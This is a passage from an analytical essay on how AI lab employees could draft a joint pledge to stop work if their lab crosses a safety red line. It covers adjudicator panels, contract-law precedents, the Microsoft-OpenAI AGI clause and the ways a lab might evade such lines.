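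The number of votes needed matters as much as who votes. The next table again uses five independent members who are each right 70% of the time. It also uses the assumption from the earlier alarm example that the lab has crossed the line on one occasion in twenty.

| Votes needed | Real crossings found | False alarms on innocent occasions | Chance that a finding is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% | 21% |
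| 4 of 5 | 53% | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% | 78% |

The colleague with a 20% cutoff would act on a bare majority, but the visa holder, whose cutoff is 75%, would act only if the panel were unanimous. Requiring unanimity would make the pledge a much weaker deterrent. By the earlier formula, crossing the line adds 67% of *L* to the lab's expected costs under majority rule, but only 17% if all five panel members must agree.

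It would be better to limit which cases reach the panel. If it heard only cases where the evidence already made a crossing as likely as not, a finding by simple majority would be correct 84% of the time, which is enough for the visa holder. The drafters might require an outside report, or complaints from two different teams, before the panel meets. But this too assumes that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the complaints.

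### When the adjudicator gives no answer

An adjudicator may miss its deadline, split evenly or never see the evidence. The pledge therefore needs a default ruling, which may determine the outcome more often than the adjudicator does. With GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, nobody could establish whether the model had long-range autonomy, so the outcome depended on whether uncertainty counted for or against the release.

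When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert about dangerous behavior by a model, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the default was to continue, and the test went on because nobody saw a need to stop it.

Pausing is a sensible default there because a false alarm wastes some computer time. Under a pledge, hundreds of people can lose their jobs over a false alarm, so signatories would not want to stop work over every unanswered question. They can choose a default for each kind of failure according to who can cause it.

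| What goes wrong | Who can cause it | A reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| The adjudicator misses its deadline | The adjudicator, or a lab that asks it to delay publication | A named substitute decides by a fixed date |
| The adjudicator is evenly divided | Nobody in particular | The trigger does not fire, and the adjudicator looks again on a set date |
| The lab denies access to the evidence | The lab | The trigger fires |

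The last default, that a refusal fires the trigger, is the harshest and the most useful. If a refusal counted as no crossing, a lab that had crossed the line could refuse and be certain to escape, whereas the panel of five would have caught it 84% of the time. When a refusal fires the trigger, even a guilty lab does better to open its files, since it then has a 16% chance of escaping. An innocent lab also prefers to cooperate, because it faces a 16% chance of a false alarm instead of a certain stoppage.

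Labs have legitimate reasons to withhold information, however, including security and obligations to other companies. A panel that wanted a stoppage could also ask for documents it knew the lab could never hand over. And no lab has agreed to recognize an employee panel, so if refusing a request fired the trigger, the pledge might take effect after the panel's first request.

This default is safer if it applies only to an evaluator that the lab has already let in. The signatories could treat access as denied if, for example, METR publicly states that Anthropic withheld information METR needed to answer a question within its remit. Redactions in a published report would not count, because the evaluator would still have seen the evidence. The clause would have no effect if the evaluator stayed silent about a refusal, so the drafters need to set a date by which the evaluator must confirm its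 access and name a substitute to ask if it doesn't.

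## What contract law says about disputed conditions

A pledge among lab employees may not be an enforceable contract. A court would have to find that the signatories meant to be legally bound, and it would struggle to calculate the damages from one colleague's failure to stop work. California also voids most agreements that restrain people from practicing a lawful profession, and a promise not to do capability work might be one of them. Even if the pledge were enforceable, few employees would want to sue a colleague for breaking it.

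Contract law is still useful as a record of how people settle disputes about conditions. Companies often promise to do something expensive if a stated event occurs, then disagree about whether it did. Judges have ruled on late paperwork, vague wording and parties who interfere with the event, all problems that could arise with a pledge. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law, covers much of what they decided. Courts often follow it, although it isn't law.

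### Conditions read to the letter

When a contract makes a duty depend on a stated event, courts usually require exactly that event. In *Oppenheimer v. Oppenheim* (1995), two firms agreed to a sublease that would take effect only if the landlord's written consent to some telephone wiring arrived by a set date. On the last day, Oppenheimer's lawyer phoned to say that the landlord had consented, but the written consent arrived 23 days later. A jury found that Oppenheimer had done nearly everything required and awarded it $1.2 million. New York's highest court ruled that this was not enough, and Oppenheimer got nothing.

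A pledge that depends on METR publishing a certain finding by March 31 would work the same way. If a METR researcher confirmed the finding by phone on March 30 and the report appeared on April 2, nobody would have to stop. This result is harsh, but every signatory would reach the same answer.

Strictness helps much less with the naive clause, because its phrase "without the safeguards it promised" is ambiguous. If the lab is running nine of its ten promised safeguards, someone must first decide whether the condition is met when any safeguard is missing or only when all of them are.

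Courts are more forgiving when a contract doesn't clearly make a detail a condition. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had put pipe of equal quality but the wrong brand into a country house, and the owner refused to make the last payment. Benjamin Cardozo's opinion for the court held that the owner had to pay, less any loss in the house's value, which was close to nothing. It added that the parties could have made the brand a strict condition by plainly saying so. Pledge drafters have the same choice about a security review that finishes four days late. They can make the deadline a strict condition, or they can excuse trivial lapses and have someone judge which lapses are trivial.

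### Conditions that depend on someone's satisfaction

The third view's clause, "if I judge that my lab has taken a serious and avoidable risk of catastrophe", resembles a contract in which one side pays only if it is satisfied. Under Section 228 of the Restatement, the preferred reading is that such a condition is met if a reasonable person in that side's position would be satisfied, as long as it is practicable to determine this.

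*Morin v. Baystone* (1983) concerned aluminum siding for a General Motors factory. The contract left acceptance strictly to the owner, and GM's representative rejected the siding because its finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. The court upheld a verdict for the installer because a factory wall is mainly functional and a reasonable owner would have accepted this one.

Some judgements involve too many factors for that test. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping center if he obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". California's supreme court held that he only had to judge the leases honestly, because their value depended on the tenants, the rent, the length of the terms and much else.

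A dispute over whether a lab left its weapons filters off is closer to the factory wall case, and colleagues could fairly tell a signatory that no reasonable engineer would see a serious risk in a ten-minute outage. One of Hatfield-Dodds's conditions, whether a lab is on net bad for the world, is closer to the leases case, and colleagues could ask only whether the signatory had decided honestly. A joint pledge is easier to police if its soft lines can be judged by what a reasonable engineer would think. Drafters should also confine the test to the size of the risk, and not ask whether a reasonable person would *stop work*. The visa holder and the colleague are both reasonable, but they have different amounts to lose, so asking that would bring back the disagreement between 75% and 20%.

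A satisfaction clause also requires someone to make the judgement. In 2001 the poultry company Tyson tried to abandon its purchase of the beef producer IBP. The contract required Tyson to make a "reasonable good faith judgment" that IBP had broken a promise before declining to close its cash offer. The opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, records testimony from Tyson's side that it had made no such judgement at the time. Tyson later argued that IBP's business had badly deteriorated, but it had not given that reason publicly when it withdrew, and the judge counted that omission against Tyson. Signatories who stop work should therefore write down their reason that day, before they know how the lab will respond.

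### Causing or preventing the event

Under Section 245 of the Restatement, people still owe a duty if their own breach contributed materially to its condition not occurring.

In March 2020 the investment firm Kohlberg agreed to buy DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations, for $550 million. The sellers could force it to complete the purchase only if its loans came through. When the pandemic began, Kohlberg asked its lenders for better terms, did not get them, and made too little effort to secure the loans it had been promised. It then argued that without the loans it could not be forced to buy the company. In *Snow Phipps v. KCake* (2021), a Delaware judge ruled that Kohlberg could not rely on a failure it had helped to cause, and ordered it to buy DecoPac.

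A buyer can also look for a reason to withdraw. According to Justia, the buyer in *Hexion v. Huntsman*, a 2008 Delaware case, first explored whether the seller's poor results allowed it to back out, then approached a valuation firm about a possible opinion that the merged company would be insolvent. The judge found that the buyer had knowingly and intentionally broken its agreement.

Applied to a pledge, the principle would prevent a panel member who opposes a stoppage from staying away to deny the panel a quorum and then using the lack of a ruling as a reason to keep working. In fairness, an engineer responsible for a promised safeguard should also not be able to delay it and then call on everyone to stop because it is missing.

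However, the person most likely to interfere is a manager, and the doctrine doesn't apply to managers because the signatories made their promises to one another and the lab promised them nothing. If a lab blocks the evaluation the trigger depends on, no legal principle treats the evaluation as failed, so the pledge needs its own default outcome for when a lab refuses.

### "Material adverse effect"

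Merger contracts often let a buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect" between signing and closing. The phrase is a broad standard, like "serious violation" in a pledge, and courts rarely find it has been met. *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius* (Slack and Glasser, 2018) reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery, the main American court for merger disputes, first found a material adverse effect in 2018, by which time many deal lawyers believed it never would.

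IBP's operating earnings in the first quarter of 2001 were 64% lower than a year earlier. At that rate, its full-year earnings would have been about half their recent average. Yet the judge, Leo Strine, held that Tyson had not made the necessary "strong showing" and ordered it to complete the purchase, though he called himself "confessedly torn". He reasoned that a long-term buyer cares about a company's earning power over years rather than months.

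In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (Laster, 2018), the court allowed the German healthcare company Fresenius to abandon its purchase of Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Akorn's full-year earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization had fallen 86%, or 51% after the company's usual adjustments, but the size of the fall mattered less than whether it would last.

| | IBP, 2001 | Akorn, 2018 |
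|---|---|---|
| Operating earnings against a year earlier | Down 64% in one quarter | Down 84% and 89% in two successive quarters, then a loss |
| Main cause | A hard winter and the cattle cycle | New competitors and a lost contract |
| What analysts expected | A recovery to normal levels the next year | Earnings over three years 63–67% lower than they had forecast at signing |
| Could the buyer withdraw? | No | Yes |

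Fresenius also won on a separate ground. Akorn had promised that it complied with drug regulations, but its test data were unreliable across the company, and a senior quality officer had approved a submission to the regulator that contained fabricated figures. Akorn estimated that repairs would cost $44 million. Fresenius put the damage at up to $1.9 billion, plus $254 million in direct costs. The judge settled on about $900 million, or 21% of Akorn's value, and held that this was material. He admitted to relying largely on his own intuition and experience, and checked the result against benchmarks such as the 20% fall that defines a bear market. He also warned, "No one should fixate on a particular percentage." The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision that December in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018).

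The comparison suggests that a panel deciding whether a lapse is serious could ask how long it lasted, how much of the lab's work it affected, and whether it was likely to recur. Anthropic's weapons filters were off for some contractors' conversations for eleven months, which is closer to Akorn's troubles than to IBP's bad winter. But the gap affected contractors, not the general public, so the panel could still find that the lab's protections as a whole had held.

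Merger lawyers also have a way to handle the excuse that everyone else is doing the same. Akorn's contract left the buyer with the risk of an industry-wide decline, unless the decline hit Akorn disproportionately. A pledge could likewise exempt a lab for dropping a safeguard that every major lab has dropped, unless it dropped more than the others. An employee who agrees with Karnofsky about competition could sign such a pledge. The danger is that if all the labs weakened their safeguards together, none of their employees would have to act.

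A standard that courts rarely enforce can still have some effect, because neither side can be sure how a judge will rule. Laster cites an unpublished study in which buyers who claimed a problem specific to the target company renegotiated the price down by 15% on average. Employees with a soft line might similarly win concessions without stopping work. But a buyer can credibly threaten to sue, while signatories could threaten only to stop work.

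### Experts, arbitrators and the swaps committees

Many contracts send disputes to someone other than a judge. In expert determination, the parties ask a specialist, often an accountant, to settle a narrow question such as how much stock was in a warehouse. The expert investigates in whatever way the contract allows and usually holds no hearing. Unless the parties agree otherwise, courts still decide what the contract means. An arbitrator is more like a private judge, who hears both sides and can decide the whole dispute. Courts will enforce the arbitrator's award with very limited review. American arbitrators can also summon witnesses and documents, and ask a court to enforce the summons.

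Of the possible adjudicators of a pledge, an outside evaluator is most like an expert, and an elected panel is most like an arbitrator. Unlike an arbitrator, though, the panel couldn't summon anyone.

The financial industry has a private system for ruling on defaults that resembles an employee panel in some respects. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a named company or government defaults. Thousands of these contracts can depend on the same default, and they would settle inconsistently if each pair of traders decided for itself whether the default had occurred. Since 2009, regional Determinations Committees set up under the rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, have ruled on these "credit events" for the whole market.

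Under the rules in force in 2018, a full committee had fifteen voting members, ten from banks that deal in swaps and five from investment firms. A ruling on a credit event required 80% of the votes, or twelve of fifteen. If neither side got that many, the question went to three outside reviewers. They could overturn the committee's preferred answer by two votes to one if no more than 60% of the committee had supported it, but had to be unanimous if more had.

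Committee members' firms often hold swaps whose value depends on the ruling, so a committee isn't as impartial as a court. The supermajority requirement and the mix of banks and investors are meant to keep any one group from ruling in its own favor. An employee panel can't copy that balance, since none of its members would gain from a stoppage.

The outside review is easier to adopt. In the earlier example, each of the panel's five members is right 70% of the time. If four or five agree, their answer stands. If they split three to two, three equally accurate outsiders decide by majority.

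| | Simple majority of five | Outside review of 3–2 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Real crossings found | 84% | 87% |
| False alarms on innocent occasions | 16% | 13% |
| Added cost to the lab of crossing, as a share of *L* | 67% | 75% |

Both error rates fall, and the outsiders are needed in only 44% of cases. The improvement depends on the outsiders making different mistakes from the panel, which is more likely if they don't work at the lab.

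The committees also rule on public information and have no power to demand documents. On March 1, 2012, the European committee decided unanimously that Greece's preparations to restructure its debt were not yet a credit event. Eight days later, Greece used a new law to force reluctant bondholders to take losses, and the committee ruled unanimously the same day that a credit event had occurred. The committee could rule that quickly because the contracts described the event in detail and Greece had acted in public.

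### A default made to order

Even a well-run committee may have to apply a bad definition. In late 2017 GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, held swaps that would pay out if the New Jersey homebuilder Hovnanian defaulted. Hovnanian could pay its debts, so GSO offered it cheap financing on the condition that it skip an interest payment of about $1 million. The payment would be owed to a Hovnanian subsidiary, which would first buy $26 million of the company's bonds. The deal also included new bonds designed to trade far below face value, which would increase the payout on the swaps.

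Solus, an investment firm that had sold such swaps and stood to lose, sued in January 2018 but failed to get a court order blocking the plan. On May 1 Hovnanian missed the payment as planned, although the US derivatives regulator had warned that an arranged default might count as market manipulation. At the end of May, just before the grace period ran out, GSO and Solus settled and Hovnanian paid the interest, so the committee never had to rule.

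The swaps' wording covered the missed payment, but a payout would not have served their purpose, which was to insure against a company running out of money. In 2019 ISDA published a new definition under which a missed payment counts only if it results from, or leads to, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or finances. Traders could apply it to existing contracts by signing up to a common amendment.

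The repair made the test less clear-cut. Anyone could see whether Hovnanian had paid, but a committee now also has to judge why a company missed a payment and what effect that had. A pledge could include a similar provision, under which a missing safeguard counts only if it reflects or causes a real increase in danger. That would exclude a gap that a signatory had engineered to start a stoppage, but it would also give the lab grounds to dispute the trigger every time a safeguard was missing.

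### Microsoft, OpenAI and the meaning of AGI

The closest precedent in the AI industry is a condition in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

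The parties could dispute how autonomous a system must be, which humans it must outperform and what share of work counts as "most". OpenAI had the power to decide whether a system qualified. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati write in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft risked losing access if OpenAI's board decided its AI could outsmart humans. OpenAI itself would have had billions of dollars at stake in the board's decision.

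Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts reports that the companies then agreed, in 2023, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", although the capacity to earn $100 billion is still a forecast. But profits don't measure how well a model works, since a model could outperform most workers and still earn little if rivals sold similar models cheaply.

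In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added an adjudicator to their agreement, an independent expert panel that would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last through 2032 either way. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* raised the question of who would choose the experts.

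As announced, the panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. That suited Microsoft, whose main worry was a premature announcement. Signatories to a pledge need a panel that can open a case itself, because the lab would have a strong incentive not to declare that a red line had been crossed.

The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the AGI clause, but Willison interprets it as ending the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone.

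In seven years, the two companies tried a general description judged by one side, a financial figure and an expert panel before settling on calendar dates. Both had excellent lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, so their experience is discouraging for anyone who wants to write a trigger based on a model's capabilities. Dates can divide revenue fairly enough, but they are of limited use to employees because they have no connection to whether a lab has behaved recklessly.

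### Without a court

Signatories can copy most of these drafting techniques, but not the way a court obtains evidence. Fresenius started with anonymous letters from a whistleblower, and a worried signatory would start with roughly the same kind of evidence. But Fresenius's contract gave it reasonable access to Akorn's staff and records, so it could send in lawyers and technical experts. When Akorn sued, both sides had to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In eleven weeks they produced 1,892 exhibits and 54 depositions. The judge ruled a little over five months after Fresenius withdrew.

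Without those powers, Akorn might have persuaded people that its problems were minor, as it tried to persuade its regulator. The AGI definition also stayed hidden for about seven years after the companies signed the contract, until it became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. An employee panel is therefore safer with a trigger that public information can prove, like those the swaps committees use. To judge events inside the lab, the panel depends on access that the lab has agreed to give someone.

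A court also supplies a standard of proof when the parties don't choose one. Fresenius had to show that its version was more likely than not, a cutoff of 50%. Under the earlier formula, that cutoff is right for someone who considers a false alarm and a missed crossing equally bad. It is too low for the visa holder and too high for the colleague, but if the pledge doesn't state a cutoff, each of them will use their own.

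Finally, a judge can order the losing party to pay or to complete the deal. Nobody can do either to a signatory who decides to keep working, so signatories will follow a ruling under a pledge only as far as they respect whoever made it. An employee who wants a condition that a court will enforce needs the lab to sign too, as in the "good reason" clauses that let some executives resign with severance pay after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem.

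## How a lab could avoid a known line

The lab won't have signed the pledge, so it can look for ways around the wording without breaking any promise to its employees. Governments have long looked for ways around one another's red lines, and the political scientist Dan Altman has studied how they do it.

In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that one side takes without permission, hoping the other will relent rather than escalate. His example is a thief who grabs a wallet and bets that the owner won't fight to get it back. *Salami Tactics* (2021) cites his finding that since the First World War, states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory this way as by threats. Of the 36 island seizures Altman counts since 1918, only the one in the Falklands led to war. Small seizures have persisted since 1945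 while large conquests have waned, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which describes his latest book.

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. Gray areas probably make up a small share of the territory states could seize, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance, though the figure doesn't show how many gray areas no state seized. In his theory, a red line is vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

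| Weakness | Example from nuclear disputes | Example from a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary: nothing separates the line from the points on either side | A limit on kilograms of enriched uranium | A limit of 10^26 operations |
| Imprecise: people can read it differently | Israel promised not to "introduce" nuclear weapons, and argued in 1968 that an untested, unannounced device didn't count | "Severe or willful violation" |
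| Incomplete: it leaves another way to the same end | A ban on separating plutonium that allows uranium enrichment | "Releases a model", which omits internal use |
| Unverifiable: nobody can tell whether someone crossed it | Work on a warhead at a secret site | "Skips a safeguard" |

Even governments with intelligence agencies struggle to detect when a red line is crossed. *A Redline for Iran?* (Foreign Affairs, 2021) warned that Iran's final steps toward a deliverable nuclear weapon would be much harder to detect because inspectors don't track them. *Refining MAIM*, by the AI safety research organization MIRI, examines a proposal for the US and China to deter each other's dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. It finds that the red lines would be unclear and impossible to monitor.

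A line can still achieve part of its purpose when someone stops just short of it. In 2012 Israel's prime minister drew a line at roughly the amount of medium-enriched uranium needed for one bomb. Iran kept its stock below that amount, partly by converting some of the uranium to another form, so Israel got part of what it wanted, although Iran kept installing centrifuges that would let it produce the rest faster. Employees would similarly gain something if a lab stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, unless the lab used the computing power it saved to reach the same ability another way.

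### Advancing by small steps

A lab can also get past a line in small steps. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagines a child whose parents say not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, then goes a little deeper and argues that it all averages out. Soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

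Schelling adds that a challenger can test a commitment and, if it meets resistance, pretend the trespass was an accident. Employees would struggle to rule this out, because real accidents look the same. Anthropic's missing filters on contractors' conversations seem to have been an oversight, but a lab that left out a safeguard to test its staff's reaction could give the same explanation.

*Salami Tactics* models how the other side should respond to a small loss. That side should accept the loss if retaliating would harm it more than the present and future losses it could expect to prevent. Suppose a lab makes ten cuts to its safeguards, each doing 2 units of irreversible harm. A stoppage would do the signatories the equivalent of 10 units of harm and have an 80% chance of preventing the current cut and all later ones. A signatory who believes the first cut will be the last expects a stoppage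 to prevent 1.6 units of harm (0.8 × 2) and keeps working. One who foresees all ten expects it to prevent 16 units and stops. A signatory who sees the pattern only at the fifth cut no longer has enough reason to stop, because six cuts remain, including the fifth, and a stoppage could be expected to prevent only 9.6 units.

Managers gain by presenting each cut as minor and final. Comparing the lab's current practices with those on the signing date removes that advantage, because the total reduction is the same however many cuts produced it.

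These campaigns are less common between states than the theory might suggest. Only a handful of times since 1918 has one state taken territory from another slice by slice. They can also go wrong, as when the Soviet Union's gradual buildup in Cuba provoked the missile crisis. But labs change their policies much more often than states move their borders, and Anthropic amended its own eight times in 21 months.

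### Rewriting the promise

The most direct way to avoid a line is to change the rule just before it applies. In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4, its first model with a stronger set of protections, which included security against theft of the model's weights. On May 14 it put version 2.2 of its policy into effect. Under that version, the security no longer had to stop theft by some additional kinds of insider. Anthropic activated the protections on May 22.

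Anthropic recorded the edit in its changelog. The previous version had already excluded sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state, so the company could describe the change as moving an existing boundary. It does not appear to have explained the timing. Anthropic may have made the edit then because it would otherwise have missed its own standard. Its staff may also, or instead, have found a fault in the requirement when they first had to meet it, which is when people usually find such faults.

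Google's removal of its limits on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 looks less like a last-minute attempt to avoid a line. The company openly deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, and promised instead to use appropriate human oversight and follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. Google signed its classified Pentagon contract almost fifteen months later, and no public evidence shows that it had this contract in mind when it changed the policy.

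A lab can also keep a promise but redefine its terms, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its threshold for automated research in July 2026. Four months later it announced that it had met the threshold anyway, so the change didn't help it avoid the line.

The clause OpenAI added in April 2025 allows it to weaken its safeguards without editing its policy again if a rival releases a high-risk system first. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to them, and that it would acknowledge the change publicly. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. If two labs had such a clause, each could cite the other's weaker safeguards as grounds for weakening its own.

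### Keeping a model outside the rule

Where a rule covers only releases, a lab can keep the model internal. Labs do hold back powerful models, as OpenAI did with its break-in prototype and Anthropic did with Model 2, but there is no public evidence that either company did so to avoid a rule. A partial release is better documented. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without the usual report on its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback, and it published a report about three weeks later.

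Testing less or later delays when a lab has to admit that a model is past a threshold. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, which OpenAI credited to more efficient, automated testing. Anthropic also had a quality-related reason for lengthening its testing interval from three months to six. Neither case shows an attempt to avoid bad results, but long gaps matter more as progress speeds up. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

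A lab can relabel a model so that a rule no longer covers it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. That label was reasonable because the model was weaker than OpenAI's best, but the case shows that whoever chooses the label also decides whether the rule applies.

A lab could stay under a limit of 10^26 operations per training run by training a model with 6 × 10^25, renaming it, and training it with 6 × 10^25 more, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53's counting method would catch this because it adds later training to the original total, but it would not catch a lab that used one large model to write the training data for another. No lab is publicly known to have split a training run to stay under a limit, and the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are not evidence that one has.

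### Going around the signatories

There is no known case of a lab moving work away from employees because they had signed a pledge, but a lab could move it to another office, a contractor or a subsidiary. The Hovnanian plan similarly relied on a subsidiary, which was owed the payment that was missed. A lab could also give more of the work to AI agents, which can't sign pledges. A trigger worded "if my team trains" would cover none of these cases, and "if my lab trains" might still not cover the contractor.

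There is also no known case of a lab dismissing people to keep a pledge from taking effect. But Google treated Gebru as having resigned once she stated her conditions, which shows that announcing a line can prompt an employer to act first. Dismissed signatories would find it hard to prove that the lab was trying to block the pledge, just as outsiders still can't tell why OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers.

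### Telling avoidance from revision

Timing is the most useful clue to whether a lab edited its policy in bad faith. An edit is more suspicious if the lab would have broken the old text within weeks, and less suspicious if the edit also tightens other rules or follows an outside review. By these tests, Anthropic's May 2025 change is the most suspicious of the three policy edits made that year, but it doesn't prove bad faith.

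A pledge doesn't have to settle intent. Under American bankruptcy law, a trustee can often recover payments that a failing company made to a favored creditor in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, without proving that anyone meant to cheat. A pledge could have a similar look-back clause:

> When a model reaches a threshold, I will judge my lab by the policy in force 90 days earlier, except where the newer text is stricter.

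This would have restored the insider rule that Anthropic dropped in May 2025. Unlike a frozen policy, it leaves older corrections in place. But it would not have covered Google's change, or the July 2026 edit to Anthropic's research threshold, which came 125 days before the company announced it had met that threshold. A longer period would cover more edits, including more made in good faith, and a lab that expects to meet a threshold in two years can still make its changes early.

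### Matching each route with a defence

| Route | Drafting defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the policy before it binds | A look-back clause | Earlier edits |
| Redefine a threshold or safeguard | Copy the definitions into the pledge | Faults in the old definitions |
| Cite a careless rival | Count any lowering of safeguards, whatever rivals do | Some employees won't sign |
| Keep the model internal | Write "trains or uses" instead of "releases" | Signatories may not know the model exists |
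| Test less or later | Treat a model as over the line if no result appears by a set date | Careless tests |
| Split or relabel a run | Add up all the training behind a model, whatever its name | Training data from other models |
| Move the work | Cover contractors, affiliates and AI agents | Work at a partner company |
| Act against signatories | Make the dismissal of a panel member a trigger unless an outsider finds good cause | Reassignment and quieter pressure |

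These defences are specific, so they miss whatever the drafters didn't imagine. Broader wording can fill the gaps, at a cost.

A purpose clause states what the trigger is meant to prevent, such as "my lab building models it can't secure or control". It helps most when a line is imprecise. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have favored the reading of OpenAI's framework that required safeguards. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) found that American policy toward Iran favored tangible indicators and paid too little attention to Iran's goals. A purpose clause also guards against that fault. But it can't easily repair an incomplete line. A panel would have to stretch the word "releases" a long way to cover a model that nobody outside the lab can use.

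Anti-avoidance wording goes further and counts any step whose main purpose is to get around the trigger. In a famous tax case, Evelyn Gregory set up a company in 1928 that lasted six days so that she could take some shares out of another company at a lower tax rate. Each step fitted the tax code's definition of a corporate reorganization, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that this was not the kind of transaction the statute was meant to cover.

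A court had the evidence and authority to make that finding. In a pledge, the same wording would turn a hard line back into a soft one, because every edit described above has an innocent explanation that someone would have to assess. The panel of five from the earlier example wrongly finds a crossing on 16% of innocent occasions. If it reviewed eight harmless amendments and its errors were independent, it would have about a 75% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Drafters can reduce that chance by letting the panel consider avoidance only after someone outside the lab has found that a model is past the threshold.

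### Using several measures

A lab that can defeat one measure may not be able to defeat three at once. Suppose a pledge uses three independent measures, each of which detects 60% of real crossings and gives a false alarm on 10% of occasions when the line was not crossed. The last column assumes that the lab can keep one of the measures from ever detecting a crossing.

| Rule | Real crossings found | False alarms | Crossings found if the lab defeats one measure |
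|---|---|---|---|
| One measure only | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% | 84% |
| Any two of three | 65% | 3% | 36% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% | 0% |

A rule that any one of the three measures can trigger is the hardest to evade. But if the lab has crossed the line on one occasion in twenty, an alarm under that rule is correct only 15% of the time, too low even for the colleague with the 20% cutoff. Requiring two of the three is a better compromise, because its alarms are correct 55% of the time and crossing would still add 33% of *L* to the expected losses of a lab that had defeated one measure. This works only if the measures have different sources. Training compute, a capability score and an internal risk rating could all come from the same lab, which might be able to influence all three.

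### Missing information and tripwires

A trigger based on missing information takes away the benefit of not testing. If a lab publishes no test results within 60 days of deploying a model, the signatories treat the model as past the threshold. The time limit needs some slack, since a strict rule would have fired when Gemini 2.5 Pro's report was only three weeks late. The trigger also works only for information that people expect by a known date. Nobody expected a notice about Anthropic's contractor filters, so its absence could not have alerted anyone.

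Altman considers a clear public policy "no panacea" and thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli. A tripwire is a small force stationed where an attacker can't avoid it, like the Western troops in West Berlin. The equivalent in a lab would be a signatory whose approval the lab needs before it starts a large training run or switches off a safeguard. Managers would have to persuade, bypass or replace that person, and the pledge could count bypassing them as a trigger. However, the lab decides who holds such a job. Altman also warns that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation, and in a lab one employee would bear most of the reaction.

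### Keeping the line secret

Signatories could announce that a line exists but hide its position, so that the lab can't design around it. Keeping the whole pledge secret would also prevent this, but a pledge that nobody outside has heard of can't influence the lab's decisions. Schelling suggests a similar tactic for a country that can't set up clear and reliable tripwires, writing that "an occasional booby trap placed at random" may serve some of the same purpose.

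Suppose a lab would profit equally from each of ten small steps, and a stoppage would cost it 20 steps' profit. If the signatories publish a line at the tenth step, the lab takes nine. If they hide the line and it is equally likely to be at any of the ten, the first step has a 10% chance of causing a stoppage. The lab would then be risking an expected loss of two steps' profit to gain one, so it should not start. This deterrent depends on a stoppage being expensive. If a stoppage cost only five steps' profit, the lab would profit most by taking about five steps, which might be more than the signatories could tolerate.

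Secrecy also makes a line much less useful to signatories. Hundreds of people can't keep a number secret for long, and if only a few know it, the rest have promised to act on a condition they haven't read. Managers could fairly complain that they had no way to comply. Drafters could avoid most of these problems by publishing the line and concealing only which measures the panel will check and when, just as a tax authority publishes the law but not which returns it will audit. The lab would then know what the line prohibits without knowing which evidence it would have to hide to cross it undetected.

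## Warning steps and review periods before a pledge takes effect

Some alarms will be mistaken, and managers may be willing to fix a real breach once someone points it out, so drafters can have the pledge take effect in stages. A signatory first asks the lab privately what happened. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the group sends formal notice, and the lab gets a set time to reply or fix the problem. Signatories stop work only after an adjudicator decides that the lab crossed the line.

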